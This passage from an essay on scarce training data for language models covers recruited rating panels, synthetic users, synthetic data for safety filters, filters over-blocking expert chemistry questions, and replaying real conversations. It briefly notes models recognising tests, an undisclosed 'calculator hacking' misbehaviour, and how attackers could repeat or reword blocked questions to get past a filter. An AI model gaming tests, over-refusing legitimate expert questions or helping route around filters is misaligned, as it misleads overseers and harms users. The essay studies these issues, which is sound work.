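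The same shortage affects research on learning from users. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) used real WildChat messages for ordinary requests but found no open dataset of people working through complex reasoning with a model, so it used simulated users who pointed out mistakes in maths solutions. Simulation is reasonable for maths, where a computer can find the mistakes, but it would be much less informative about what a widow would think of a condolence letter.

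### Recruited panels

Where an answer depends on people's values, a company can recruit the people who are missing from its ratings. The two best-known public efforts are PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, and Meta's Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Both are more varied than HH-RLHF:

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
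|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People who made them | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Group balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | 473 people in the US and UK | 2,215 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Median comparisons per person | Unknown | 19 | 67 |

Meta paid its annotators between $28 and $90 an hour. At each turn, they chose among four answers, sometimes to a prompt they were given and sometimes to one of their own, and they explained 44 per cent of their choices. At least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree.

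Before building the dataset, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and chose among answers that reflected different values. The answers varied on two scales, one from traditional and religious to secular values and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. Choices varied widely within every country. When 21 AI models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The range of the models' answers covered only 41 per cent of the participants' scores.

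Better recruitment can't show whether people would prefer a kind of answer they aren't offered. If a religious user asks for comfort after a death and all four answers are secular, we can't tell from her choice whether she wanted a religious one. When answers were generated in the usual way, only 15 per cent of sets of four included one that reflected traditional values. Asking a single model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60 per cent.

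Zhang and colleagues then trained models on both kinds of answers to PRISM's prompts. An AI judge picked whichever answer better fitted a chosen value. With the usual answers, training barely moved the models towards that value, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With the more varied answers, the retrained models beat the originals in roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. Because an AI judge made the choices, these results show what models can learn from the available answers, but not which answers people would have chosen.

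The way researchers ask questions also affects the results. *PLURAL* (2026) points out that Community Alignment's annotators were told to discuss "something important to you or that represents your values". This is a sensible way to find disagreements about values, but a poor measure of how often people bring values up. Recruiting raters also doesn't automatically reduce flattery, as the paid workers behind HH-RLHF showed.

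A panel that represents the public can correct a shortage of Brazilians or older people in the ratings. It will include very few toxicologists, though, so a company still needs specialists to judge answers to specialist questions.

AI models are a poor replacement for the panel. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), researchers gave models people's demographic details and had the models answer surveys as those people. The models added nothing beyond what the demographics implied, and did substantially worse on questions about values. They also exaggerated the differences between groups two- to fourfold. A company that used them to replace missing data from a country could train its model on a stereotype of that country. The study tested only this way of simulating people, so other methods may do better.

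### Training data for safety filters

Safety filters have the opposite problem, a shortage of harmful requests. Real requests for help with a chemical weapon are rare, and a company can't wait to collect thousands of them, so developers generate examples from written rules. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open filter built from about 1.26 million such examples. Of these, 35 per cent are harmful, 47.9 per cent are harmless but closely resemble harmful requests, and the rest are ordinary. The harmless lookalikes train the filter to distinguish, for example, a question about how a poison works from a request for help poisoning someone.

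A filter trained on generated examples can still work poorly for experts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's filters wrongly blocked 1.5 per cent of chemistry questions from MMLU, but 26.05 per cent of those from GPQA, a harder test written by specialists. Larger filters made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of security, so Anthropic attributed most of the problem to the filters' limited ability. A shortage of harmless expert questions in the training data could also have contributed.

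Synthetic labels can also be too neat. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) trained classifiers to identify why a model had refused a request. Each synthetic example had exactly one correct reason, but the four people who labelled real refusals often saw more than one plausible reason. The classifiers became overconfident when researchers tested them on those real refusals.

Real mistakes are most useful for finding what the people who wrote the rules overlooked. If a nurse reports that a filter blocked a question about lab results, the developer can correct the rule and generate a thousand similar questions. Anthropic uses such reports to narrow its filters, but it gets none from a nurse who closes the window without complaining or from an attacker whose request got through.

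### Answering some blocked requests on purpose

A company could also answer a small, random share of the requests that its filter would otherwise block. Suppose the filter blocks 10,000 questions a month that reviewers consider borderline but safe. Answering 2 per cent of them would produce 200 conversations, each of which counts as 50 under the reweighting formula. If users correct a mistake in 60 of those conversations, the company can estimate that they would do so in about 30 per cent of all 10,000, give or take 6 points.

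The trial would have to exclude the most dangerous requests, so the data would still contain no answers to them. The company should also tell users about the trial and let them opt out. But users can't consent for other people who might be hurt by a bad answer, which is a good reason to limit the trial to questions where the likely harm is small.

Attackers could also exploit random selection by repeating a question. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of being answered, someone who sends the same question 50 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. The company could apply the same decision every time a question is repeated, though a determined attacker would reword the question or open more accounts. Restricting the trial to vetted users would be safer but would bring back the bias towards large institutions. No AI company appears to have published results from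 a trial like this.

Replaying old conversations is safer because nobody receives the new answers. Before releases, OpenAI uses a method it calls Deployment Simulation, in which a new model answers requests from past conversations and the company examines the results. In principle, a company could also replay blocked questions it has kept, such as questions about chemistry, and ask experts to mark the answers. It would learn whether the chemistry was right, but not what users would have asked next or whether they could have used the answers.

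### Problems that nobody thought to test

The best argument for using real conversations is that people can't write tests for problems they haven't imagined. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that hand-written and synthetic prompts can be narrow, and that models may recognise them as tests. According to AlgeriaTech News, OpenAI replayed 1.3 million conversations and correctly predicted whether failure rates would rise or fall 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for standard benchmarks. The replays also revealed a new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.1, called "calculator hacking", that the usual tests had missed.

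That is strong evidence for testing models on real requests, but it doesn't show that companies must train on them. A company could find a problem in its logs and then hire experts to write examples that fix it. It may not need private logs to find the problem, since *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that replaying public chat datasets also gave useful forecasts of how often models misbehave in real use.

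Users' real reactions are also a limited source of training data. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages in WildChat and found that only 1 per cent were positive. Some of the negative ones were complaints about correct refusals.

Real conversations don't reveal everything either. OpenAI considers purpose-built tests better for rare but severe dangers. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of 1.3 million has only about a 12 per cent chance of including it. The company would also have to ask a pharmacologist in an unsupported country, or give her access, to learn what she needs.
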